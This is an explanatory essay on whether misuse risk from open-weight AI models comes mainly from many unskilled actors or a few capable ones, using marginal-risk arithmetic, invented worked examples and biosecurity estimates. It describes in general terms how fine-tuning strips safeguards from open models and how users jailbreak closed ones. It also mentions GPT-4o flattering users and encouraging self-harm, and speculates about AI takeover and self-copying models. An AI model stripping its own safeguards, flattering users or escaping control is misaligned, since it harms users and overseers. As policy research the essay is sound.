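# Whether open-weight risk comes from many weak actors or a few strong ones

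## Open weights, marginal risk and the two kinds of attacker

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Examples include Meta's Llama and two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service its developer controls. Publishing the weights helps researchers, small companies and anyone who needs to keep data on their own machines. It also helps people who mean harm, and the developer cannot take the model back. People who study the danger disagree about who accounts for most of it. Some expect the added harm to come mainly from large numbers of unskilled people who each gain a little. Others expect it to come mainly from a few capable groups that gain enough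 to do something they could not do before.

### What changes when the weights are public

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates an answer from a request. The developer sets them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights little by little to improve the output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Copying the weights costs very little, so anyone who downloads them gets a trained model without paying to train it.

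While a model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, every request passes through those computers, so the developer can screen requests and answers, keep a log, close an abusive customer's account or withdraw the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five things that change once the weights are public: more people have access, users can customise the model freely, they can run it on their own machines, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and the developer can no longer see or police what people do with it.

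Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, unveiled in July 2026, illustrates how open weights widen access. Three days after the unveiling, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explained that publishing the weights would let other organisations host and modify K3 themselves. A developer can attach a licence to its weights or restrict who may download them, but can do little to enforce either. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as a case where such restrictions failed.

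Customisation often means fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user picks. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. The same technique strips out default safeguards, the refusals and filters that a developer ships with a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people had already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Filters outside the model are even easier to defeat, because the user can leave them switched off.

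Anyone who owns or rents enough hardware can run an open model without sending data to its developer. Hospitals and banks value this confidentiality, and a fraudster might too. Some monitoring is still possible when firms host models for paying customers, because those firms know which models they are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some oversight with them. This wouldn't cover models run on private machines, where no hosting firm is involved.

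Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate that a developer cannot recall open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have published a corrected file but could not have removed the faulty copies.

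Open and closed models differ only in degree on some points. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed that users also get round the safeguards of closed models, both with carefully worded prompts, or "jailbreaks", and by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. The danger added by publishing a model is therefore smaller than the model's total danger, because some of that danger would exist anyway.

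### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and older technology already allow. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step assessment framework around this idea, and NTIA also based its analysis on the concept.

NTIA counts a risk from releasing a model's weights as marginal only if it goes beyond the risk already posed by other technologies, closed models and existing open models. Suppose a model explains how to pick a common door lock. Releasing its weights adds no burglary risk if a web search turns up the same lesson just as easily. It adds little if a closed model already gives the lesson to any subscriber who asks, or if an open model released last year teaches it, because people have already downloaded thousands of copies that can't be recalled. NTIA concedes that marginal risks are hard to assess. Researchers mostly study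 models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

Always comparing a new release with the last one can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even though each release looked acceptable on its own. If ten releases in a row each raised the existing risk by 5 per cent, the total increase would be 63 per cent. NTIA also cautions that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

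Marginal risk doesn't count how the release helps defenders. Security staff at a hospital, for instance, may use an open model to find security flaws in their own network without revealing it to an outside company. Net risk is marginal risk minus the harm that defenders prevent with the same release.

### Uplift, weak actors and strong actors

Whether a web search is a fair substitute for a model depends on who is searching. A chemist can piece together information from scattered papers that a layman would not recognise as useful. The debate therefore needs to measure uplift, the usual term for how much a model improves what a particular person or group can do. Satellite navigation, for example, gives a lot of uplift to a visitor driving across a strange city and almost none to a taxi driver who has worked there for twenty years.

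Uplift is modest when it helps attackers do a kind of harm they could already do, but faster, more cheaply or more successfully, as when a gang of scammers writes its letters in half the time. It is decisive when it lets someone do a kind of harm they couldn't do before, as when a person who can't program produces working malware.

A weak actor is a person or small group with little relevant skill, money or organisation, such as a teenager with a grudge against his school. A strong actor is a group that already has experts, money and time, such as a state intelligence service or an extortion gang that employs programmers.

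Attackers vary between these two extremes, and along more than one dimension. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates six: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A virologist acting alone would score high on knowledge and perhaps low on everything else. Zhang also describes five levels of attacker that the research organisation RAND defined for a study of how thieves might steal model weights. The lowest level is amateurs, and the highest is the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. The second-lowest is a single proficient individual with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment, who fits neither "weak" nor "strong" very well.

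### The two positions

The case for worrying most about weak actors is that many more people have some wish to do serious harm than have the skill, and lack of skill is a large part of what holds them back. Open weights can help all of them, since they can remove the model's refusals and nobody monitors their use. Even if each person gains only a little, the total added risk can exceed what a handful of professionals would contribute.

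Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument about AI in general in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a sentence that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined a "disturbed loner" whom AI raises to the ability of a virologist with a doctorate. In passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reprinted, he suggested that unskilled people might gain the most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He was concerned about the chance of an attack "added up across millions of people" and a few years, and did not expect attacks as soon as they became possible. The loner is a weak actor, but AI makes a decisive difference to what he can do, so how skilled an attacker is and how much the attacker gains are separate questions, though much of the debate treats them as one.

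The opposing case is that the risk comes mainly from a few strong actors, because a serious attack takes equipment, money, patience and people who can work together in secret, as well as information. A better model may give a capable group the one thing it lacks, while an amateur with the same model would still lack most of the rest. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this risk is "concentrated among well-resourced actors".

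The size of the best open model partly supports their view. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.5 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. But an attacker can rent a machine, pay a host that doesn't screen its customers, or use a smaller model. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on policy for open-weight models, reports that among the ten most downloaded open text models on the hosting site Hugging Face, some are about 400 times the size of others.

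Many authors see risk from both kinds of attacker. Tse and colleagues emphasize well-resourced actors, but they also describe how one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The harm may then come from many unskilled people, though it depends on the work of a few skilled ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise combines a warning about well-resourced actors with a prediction that future models will help motivated users of average expertise. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, named both hostile states and malicious non-state actors when it set out the risks of open models.

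Others think most of the risk comes from attackers with moderate skills and resources. Zhang compiled the descriptions of attackers in AI companies' safety policies. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind expects "low to medium resourced actors" to gain the most. Anthropic's policy refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and for novel weapons it gives the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Such a team may know enough to use a model's advice and still need it, because it lacks the support of a state laboratory.

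### Why the choice of attacker matters

Developers often estimate uplift by comparing the results of trial participants who have the model with those of participants who do not. If the participants are novices, the trial gives no direct evidence about what a trained biologist would gain. Zhang asks whether testers should count a success within five attempts or within a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker can spend. Tse and colleagues hold that developers of open-weight models should assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and a test of the model as shipped, refusals included, can greatly underestimate this.

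Marginal risk also depends on what the attacker could use instead of the open model. For a teenager with a grudge, the alternative may be a search engine, or a closed model that refuses and may report him. An intelligence service may have its own specialists, or a model it built or stole. The same release can therefore add a lot to the risk from the teenager and almost nothing to the risk from the intelligence service.

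Remedies also differ in which kind of attacker they stop. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a dangerous model from a hosting site puts a significant barrier in front of many casual users, while motivated actors can still find a copy. Removing hazardous material from the training data keeps the model from learning it, and they report that this can work ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defences that developers add afterwards. Yet Tse and colleagues point out that a user can supply the missing material along with the question, and a group with its own experts is the most likely to know what to supply. Withholding the weights is the surest measure against such a group, but it gives up every benefit of openness. The US government declined to require it when NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) called for monitoring without mandatory restrictions. A developer can also delay releasing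 the weights. With GLM-5.3, an open model from 2026, vetted security partners examined the model before access was broadened, and the full weights were released once the safety evaluations were complete.

### How far open models are behind

How much a delay can achieve depends on how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days on 3 December 2026, using an index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

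The 93 days include the time since the weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release was 64 days, which is the more useful figure for anyone preparing a defence because it measures the time from when the public could first use that level of ability through a closed service to when anyone could download it. Earlier releases generally had somewhat longer lags: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

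Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, these results suggest that public tests understate the lag. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would give them more warning than everyone else. The gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, can also be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores.

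Ten months is a short time to change a law or replace old software across a hospital system, and two months is much shorter. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict access the same day. Everyone else has until a comparable open model is released to prepare. After that, both weak and strong actors can use the ability.

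## How risk adds up across many weak actors and a few strong ones

Whether weak or strong actors account for most of the marginal risk depends partly on how many of each try to cause harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A large group that seldom succeeds can do more total harm than a small group that often does, or much less. Nobody knows most of these numbers well, but setting them out makes it easier to see what each side of the dispute has to assume.

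### The formula

The harm to expect in a year from one class of actors is the product of four quantities:

*harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success*

The result is an average. If a shop has a one in ten chance of losing $5,000 to a burglar this year, its expected loss is $500, though it will lose either $5,000 or nothing.

Releasing a model's weights can change any of the four quantities. It may draw in people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, let each of them try more often, make more attempts succeed, or make each success more damaging. Marginal risk is the change in yearly harm that the release causes, summed over all the classes:

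*marginal risk = sum over classes of (harm per year with the release − harm per year without it)*

The sum has to include every class of actor because a single open-weight release reaches all of them at once, and the developer can't choose which ones get access. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones.

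Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this way of estimating risk to the nuclear industry, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events and giving each a probability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the four quantities above to cyberattacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar split for catastrophic terrorism. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to increase the number of attempts and their chance of success, and somewhat less likely to increase the severity of attacks.

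The result depends heavily on what AI-assisted attackers are compared with. Murray and colleagues compare them with attackers who get almost no help from AI. That comparison works for measuring the effect of AI as a whole, but it overstates the effect of a single open release, because closed models and earlier open ones would exist without that release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the form of release as a separate multiplier. It equals 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service and falls below 1 if only vetted customers get access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because the developer no longer controls their use. The paper's values are illustrative guesses, and nobody has yet measured the multiplier for a real release.

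### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose there are 100,000 weak actors who each make an average of 0.01 attempts a year, or 1,000 in total. Before the release, one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each success does $10 million of harm, so weak actors cause $10 million of harm a year. The release doubles the chance of success to 0.002. Weak actors now succeed twice a year and cause $20 million of harm, so the release has added $10 million a year.

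Suppose there are also 20 strong actors who each make 0.5 attempts a year, or 10 in total. The release raises their chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20, and each success does $100 million of harm, so their yearly harm rises from $100 million to $200 million. This increase is ten times the increase from the weak actors, although the release doubled the success rate of both classes.

This result reverses if the release raises the weak actors' chance of success to 0.02 instead of 0.002. They then succeed 20 times a year and do $200 million of harm, $190 million more than before the release. The strong actors still add only $100 million.

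Suppose the weak actors' chance is again 0.002, and the strong actors could get 90 per cent of their gain elsewhere, perhaps from a model they built or stole. Their chance of success would have reached 0.19 without the release, so the release adds only 0.01. Over ten attempts at $100 million per success, the release adds $10 million in expected harm from strong actors, the same as from weak ones.

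| Case (invented figures) | Harm added through weak actors | Harm added through strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes double their chance of success | $10 million | $100 million |
| Weak actors' chance rises to 0.02 | $190 million | $100 million |
| As in the top row, but strong actors get 90% of their gain elsewhere | $10 million | $10 million |

Harm per success can also change which group poses more risk. If each success by a strong actor cost $1 billion, as a long blackout might, the tie in the bottom row would become $10 million for weak actors and $100 million for strong ones.

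In this example, each extra percentage point of success is worth $100 million a year among the weak actors and only $10 million among the strong ones, because the weak actors make so many more attempts. The strong actors still add more in the top row because their success rate rises by ten percentage points, while the weak actors' rises by a tenth of one. On these figures, anyone who thinks weak actors matter most has to show that a model can raise their success rate by about one percentage point, while the case for strong actors depends on showing that they couldn't get the same help elsewhere.

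Comparing proportional gains can therefore be misleading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. If the strong actors in the example raised their chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, an increase of only a tenth, they would add $50 million of harm, five times as much as the weak actors add by doubling their chance of success.

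Estimates for real attacks don't consistently favour either side. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state services. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. But they did not find that AI generally helped low-skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, or the reverse. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all scenarios.

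These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Nine human experts estimated the risk for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the others, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. In the scenario where they could compare the two methods, the human estimates showed a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones. AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. This is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which pulled the averages down. These two results therefore support the weak-actor position less than they seem to.

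### Why some gains add almost nothing

The weak actors' chance of success rose to 0.002 in one version of the example and to 0.02 in another. A single step in an attack could account for that difference. An attacker usually has to complete a series of steps, and failing at any one ruins the attempt. The overall chance of success is then the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones.

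In an attack with three steps, again using invented figures, a weak actor might have a 0.2 chance of finding the right information, a 0.01 chance of doing the practical work correctly and a 0.5 chance of avoiding detection. Multiplying these gives a 0.001 chance of success, the starting figure in the example. A model that doubles the chance of finding the information raises the total to 0.002. Even a model that makes finding it certain raises the total only to 0.005, because 99 in 100 weak actors would still fail at the practical work. But if the model doubles the chance of finding the information and also coaches the user well enough to raise the chance of doing the practical work correctly to 0.1, the total rises to 0.02.

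Hacking tests show a similar threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite an exercise in which a model must complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps but never reached the end in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished two attempts out of ten and Claude Mythos Preview finished six. A model's average number of steps can therefore rise for months before it can complete an attack.

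Biological weapons involve several thresholds. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Many of the experts he interviewed compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Removing one defence raises the risk, though by less if the others are solid, and removing several can multiply it.

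Impatience is another barrier. Drawing on case studies and surveys, Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month on a project, about 16 per cent would spend six months and 8 per cent would spend a year. A model that helps only people willing to work for a year would help few would-be attackers. To raise the success of the whole class by much, it would have to shorten the work enough for people who stop after a few months to finish.

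### When a weak actor becomes a capable one

Decisive uplift, as in Amodei's example of the loner, makes it harder to say whether an attacker is weak or strong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a similar argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He argues that the people who know how to make a biological weapon are rarely the people who want to use one, and that AI could close that gap.

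In the worked example, the average weak actor does $100 of harm a year before the release, and the average strong actor does $10 million a year after it. If the release turned 10 of the 100,000 weak actors into strong ones, it would add about $100 million of harm a year, as much as it adds by helping the 20 existing strong actors. Two people who both expect this harm could attribute it to weak actors or to strong ones, depending on whether they classify attackers by their ability before or after the release.

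However, an actor's strength depends on more than skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that limited expertise and the physical work still hold back people acting alone, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment.

Righetti estimated what would happen if AI overcame more of these limits. He divided people with enough money to attempt an attack into three groups: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He estimated that a hypothetical AI system that could coach them through laboratory work and help them plan would raise the share able to make a virus in a laboratory from 20 to 40 per cent among the biologists, from 1 to 11 per cent among the graduates and from 0.1 to 1 per cent among the others. Allowing for obstacles outside the laboratory,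 he estimated that the number of people who could engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

The mix of likely attackers would also change. Righetti estimated how many people in each class would try in a given year. Multiplying his rounded figures for class size, laboratory success and willingness to try, and ignoring the chance of getting caught, puts biologists at slightly more than half of the expected attackers before the AI coaching. With the coaching, biologists make up about a tenth and science graduates about 70 per cent. Many of those graduates would have been weak actors in this field before the coaching, and some could start an epidemic after it.

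Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without the coach and about 1 per cent with it, though his range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave a central estimate of 0.6 per cent. The calculation leaves out states and larger groups, so we can't use it to judge whether lone attackers would add more risk than those actors would.

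### Equal averages, unequal danger

A hundred events a year that each cost $1 million cost $100 million in total. A 1 per cent chance each year of a single event costing $10 billion has the same expected annual cost, but its effects on people are very different, because most years bring no loss and a rare year brings a $10 billion one.

If the smaller events are independent and average a hundred a year, nearly every year will bring between 70 and 130 of them, and firms, insurers and the police can plan for that. The single large event happens in only one year out of 100, but it costs as much as a century of the smaller ones. It may also bankrupt the insurers who were supposed to pay for it, or fill the hospitals so that people with other illnesses die too. These further losses can make one $10 billion event worse than ten thousand separate $1 million events.

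It is also harder to learn from experience how likely a rare event is. A police force that handles scams every week soon knows roughly how common they are. But twenty years without a catastrophe does little to show whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, because the chance of getting through those years without one is 82 per cent at the lower risk and 54 per cent at the higher.

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths has the same shape. He puts the average toll from lone attacks at 14,000 deaths a year with the AI coach, up from 2,000. There would hardly ever be a year with 14,000 deaths. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the remaining year about 2.5 million people might die. (These are central estimates from simulations, so they don't multiply exactly.)

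Extreme outcomes also had a large effect on the ransomware estimates that Murray and colleagues collected from human experts. The average was higher than the entire middle half of the results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of it. The estimates became more lopsided as the experts considered more capable AI.

Some people therefore refuse to average the worst harms with ordinary ones. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition rooted in arms control that treats some risks as intolerable and calls for prohibiting their source, as treaties do with chemical and biological weapons. This approach focuses on whoever can cause a catastrophe. That is often a strong actor, but an attacker with few resources could also cause a very large loss by releasing a contagious virus, which spreads without further help.

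### When attempts outnumber the people who stop them

In practice, the chance that an attempt succeeds may depend on how many attempts there are, a possibility this section has so far left out. Suppose a police unit can investigate 900 frauds a year and stops every one it investigates. If criminals attempt 1,000 frauds, 100 go ahead. If an open model lets them attempt 2,000, then 1,100 go ahead, so doubling the attempts raises the number that go ahead elevenfold. Moderators who review posts by hand have the same problem when there are more posts than they can review. Strong actors may benefit as well, since investigators busy with amateurs have less time to notice a professional.

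Defenders can respond by hiring more people or automating the work, and a filter may recognise a thousand similar messages more easily than one carefully written message. Attackers who try more often also give the police more chances to find them. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attempts per actor was never the largest source of change in expected harm. The simulated experts gave the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as reasons. But the models do not directly link the number of attempts to the chance that each one succeeds, so they are weak evidence about whether defenders would be overwhelmed.

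### Easy destruction and incentives to strike

The distinction between danger from many weak actors and danger from a few strong ones appeared in earlier work on technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked whether some future invention might devastate civilisation unless societies changed how they police and govern themselves. He set a high bar for devastation, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He assumed that police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, that countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and that people have widely varying motives.

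The most extreme form of the weak-actor position is Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, in which physicists in the 1930s discover an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people some would, whether from hatred, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity. Each might destroy only one city, but hundreds of them could bring down civilisation. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want destruction make devastation extremely likely.

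The more damage one use of a technology does, the fewer people need to be able to use it for it to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom considers a bomb with a small yield that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a disease that would kill billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough.

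His Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", concerns powerful actors. In this scenario, only large states can build nuclear weapons, but a new technology makes it easy to track the submarines that carry them. Whichever side attacks first can then destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation, so fear of striking second may push both sides towards war. Ordinary people gain no new capability, but states that already had the weapons now have a stronger reason to use them. In the formula, this mainly raises the number of attempts per actor.

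People who worry about strong actors and open weights usually have a different mechanism in mind, in which a model gives a group a capability it lacked. Tests of what a model can do help assess that risk, but they are little help in assessing the risk from an intelligence service that can already attack and holds back for fear of retaliation. For that service, the important question would be whether the model makes an attack safer or more rewarding, for instance by making it harder to trace.

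Bostrom also describes a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many ordinary people each do slight damage because it benefits them, as in a far worse version of global warming. AI-assisted fraud is closer to this than to easy nukes, because fraudsters want money rather than destruction. However, the losses from fraud fall far short of the level of damage Bostrom's definition requires.

Bostrom leaves open whether any inventions of these kinds remain to be discovered. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. He also warns against relying too much on governance as the remedy.

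### How cheaper computing spreads a capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how a dangerous capability spreads to more people over time. The cost of training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. It fell because chips did more calculations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer calculations for the same result.

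In their model, the performance a developer can achieve depends on how much it spends on computing for training. Over time, the same spending yields better performance, which they call the performance effect. Any given level of performance also gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. The biggest spenders therefore keep advancing while others reach levels of performance that the biggest spenders had reached earlier.

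Pilz and colleagues give the example of a "Capability X" that appears once a model is good enough. A company with a very large budget gets it first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By the time the individual gets it, the first company has a much better model and may have found another capability that nobody else can reproduce. If Capability X is dangerous, the best-funded developers are likely to encounter it first, but others will soon have it too.

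Both sides of the dispute over open weights can find support in these two effects. The access effect increases the number of weak actors with a given capability, while the performance effect keeps giving the best-funded developers new capabilities. But those developers are not necessarily the strong actors in the dispute. An extortion gang may employ excellent programmers but have no prospect of training a leading model, so it depends on a model someone else has trained, just as an amateur does.

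Pilz and colleagues note that publishing the weights shortens this process. An individual can get the capability once a developer with a large budget publishes a model that has it, without waiting for training to become affordable. Theft has a similar effect for the thieves, whom Pilz and colleagues expect to be sophisticated actors such as states, competitors and major terrorist groups.

Those with the strongest models may be able to protect others for a time. For example, a company could use a better model to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This protection may be less reliable in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

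The advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly matters and latecomers can catch up. If some kinds of attack have a similar ceiling, an old open model may be as useful to an attacker as the newest closed one.

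## The argument that many weak actors drive the risk

The argument that weak actors account for most of the added danger has four premises:

1. Lack of skill stops most of the people who would otherwise do serious harm.
2. An open-weight release removes that barrier for people who have no other way past it.
3. These people are so numerous that their harm adds up, even if each has only a small chance of success.
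4. Defences designed for rare attacks fail when attacks become common.

The premises fit some harms better than others. They fit fake sexual images closely, because many people want to make such images and can do so on a home computer. They fit biological weapons much less well, although a single success could be catastrophic.

### Whether skill is what stops people

People wanted to make fake sexual pictures of others long before AI made it easy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a convincing fake used to take time and experience with editing software, while early AI tools were hard to use or gave poor results. In 2022, new image generators let people with little training produce realistic pictures quickly. The number of fakes rose steeply, so for this harm, lack of skill had clearly been holding people back.

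Making a biological weapon also takes physical work, and Righetti expected 99 in 100 people without a science degree to fail at it even with an AI coach. Supporters of the premise can reply that the remaining 1 per cent is about 2 million people, though that figure doesn't account for obstacles outside the laboratory. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work test how much a model helps them.

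The attacker also needs materials from a supplier. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. Refusing an order stops an amateur whether the instructions came from an open model or a textbook.

### People with no other route

Default safeguards mainly deter weak actors, so being able to remove those safeguards from an open model makes the most difference to people who couldn't have bypassed them in a closed one.

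People also misuse closed models, and where they can do so easily, an equally good open model adds little risk. The usual reply is that the developer of a closed model can strengthen a weak safeguard for every user at once and search its logs for the people responsible. That only helps if the developer chooses to do it. So the better companies guard their closed models, the more risk an open release adds.

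A weak actor may also already have an older open model. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that there is little point in making the next model safe when unsafe ones are already in circulation. One of their reasons is that extra effort deters some people even when it can't stop everyone. Their reply is strongest when the new model would be noticeably better or easier to use than the old ones.

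### How many people would try

The third premise depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which may be a tiny fraction of those who could. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release gives 10 million people the ability to cause a disaster. If one in a million of them tries in a given year, there will be ten attempts a year. At one in a billion, there will be one attempt a century, and nobody can directly measure rates as low as these.

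In a 2025 forum post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. Greenblatt's rough guess was that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than making them available only behind strong safeguards.

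Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought the releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. An average of 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19.

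Greenblatt's readers questioned whether enough people want to do this. One recalled a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier asked for plots that would let terrorists do great damage with few resources. Many of the entries needed no biological weapon, yet terrorists don't carry out such plans. This counts against the first premise as well as the third. If people pass over destructive plans they could already carry out, something other than lack of skill is stopping them. A group that wants territory or recruits, for instance, has little use for a disease that would kill its own supporters.

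Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be attackers reduces the risk substantially. But he didn't think anyone could be confident that there were too few to produce even a few slightly competent attempts, which is all his estimate requires. He also suggested that an early attack with heavy press coverage could inspire imitators, as seems to happen with mass shootings in the United States. If so, the number of past attackers would be a poor guide to the number of future ones. This is possible but speculative, because no such trend has started and terrorists have a long record of choosing simpler methods.

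### How much weight the estimate can bear

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that closed models have safeguards that work. If those safeguards fail, some of the same deaths would happen without any open release. The estimate also assumes that defences stay roughly as they were in 2025. He thought strict checks on DNA orders and on the people placing them could remove most of the risk from models at this level. Developers could also leave virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be.

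Righetti estimated that an AI coach would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year from lone attackers, about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure. The estimate is lower because the epidemics Righetti considered would typically kill far fewer people than the Covid-scale pandemics Greenblatt had in mind. Righetti still expected a larger rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt did.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives forecasts for an even larger disaster, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity. The implied risk was 0.04 per cent a year up to 2030 and 0.06 per cent a year from then until 2050 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Among experts in the field it was 0.18 and 0.35 per cent. These figures cover every possible attacker, including states. Greenblatt's increase from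 open weights alone exceeds the superforecasters' total, although his figure is for a pandemic less than half as deadly. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should probably think his estimate of 0.1 points too high, though one of his own readers thought it too low.

Despite the expected deaths, Greenblatt did not conclude that people worried about AI should campaign against such releases. He estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans. Open weights let outside researchers study how to prevent this, and they show the public what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but he was too unsure of the benefits to argue for releasing the models either. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research or keep copies of themselves running without human help, and probably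 also once they could speed up the design of new biological weapons.

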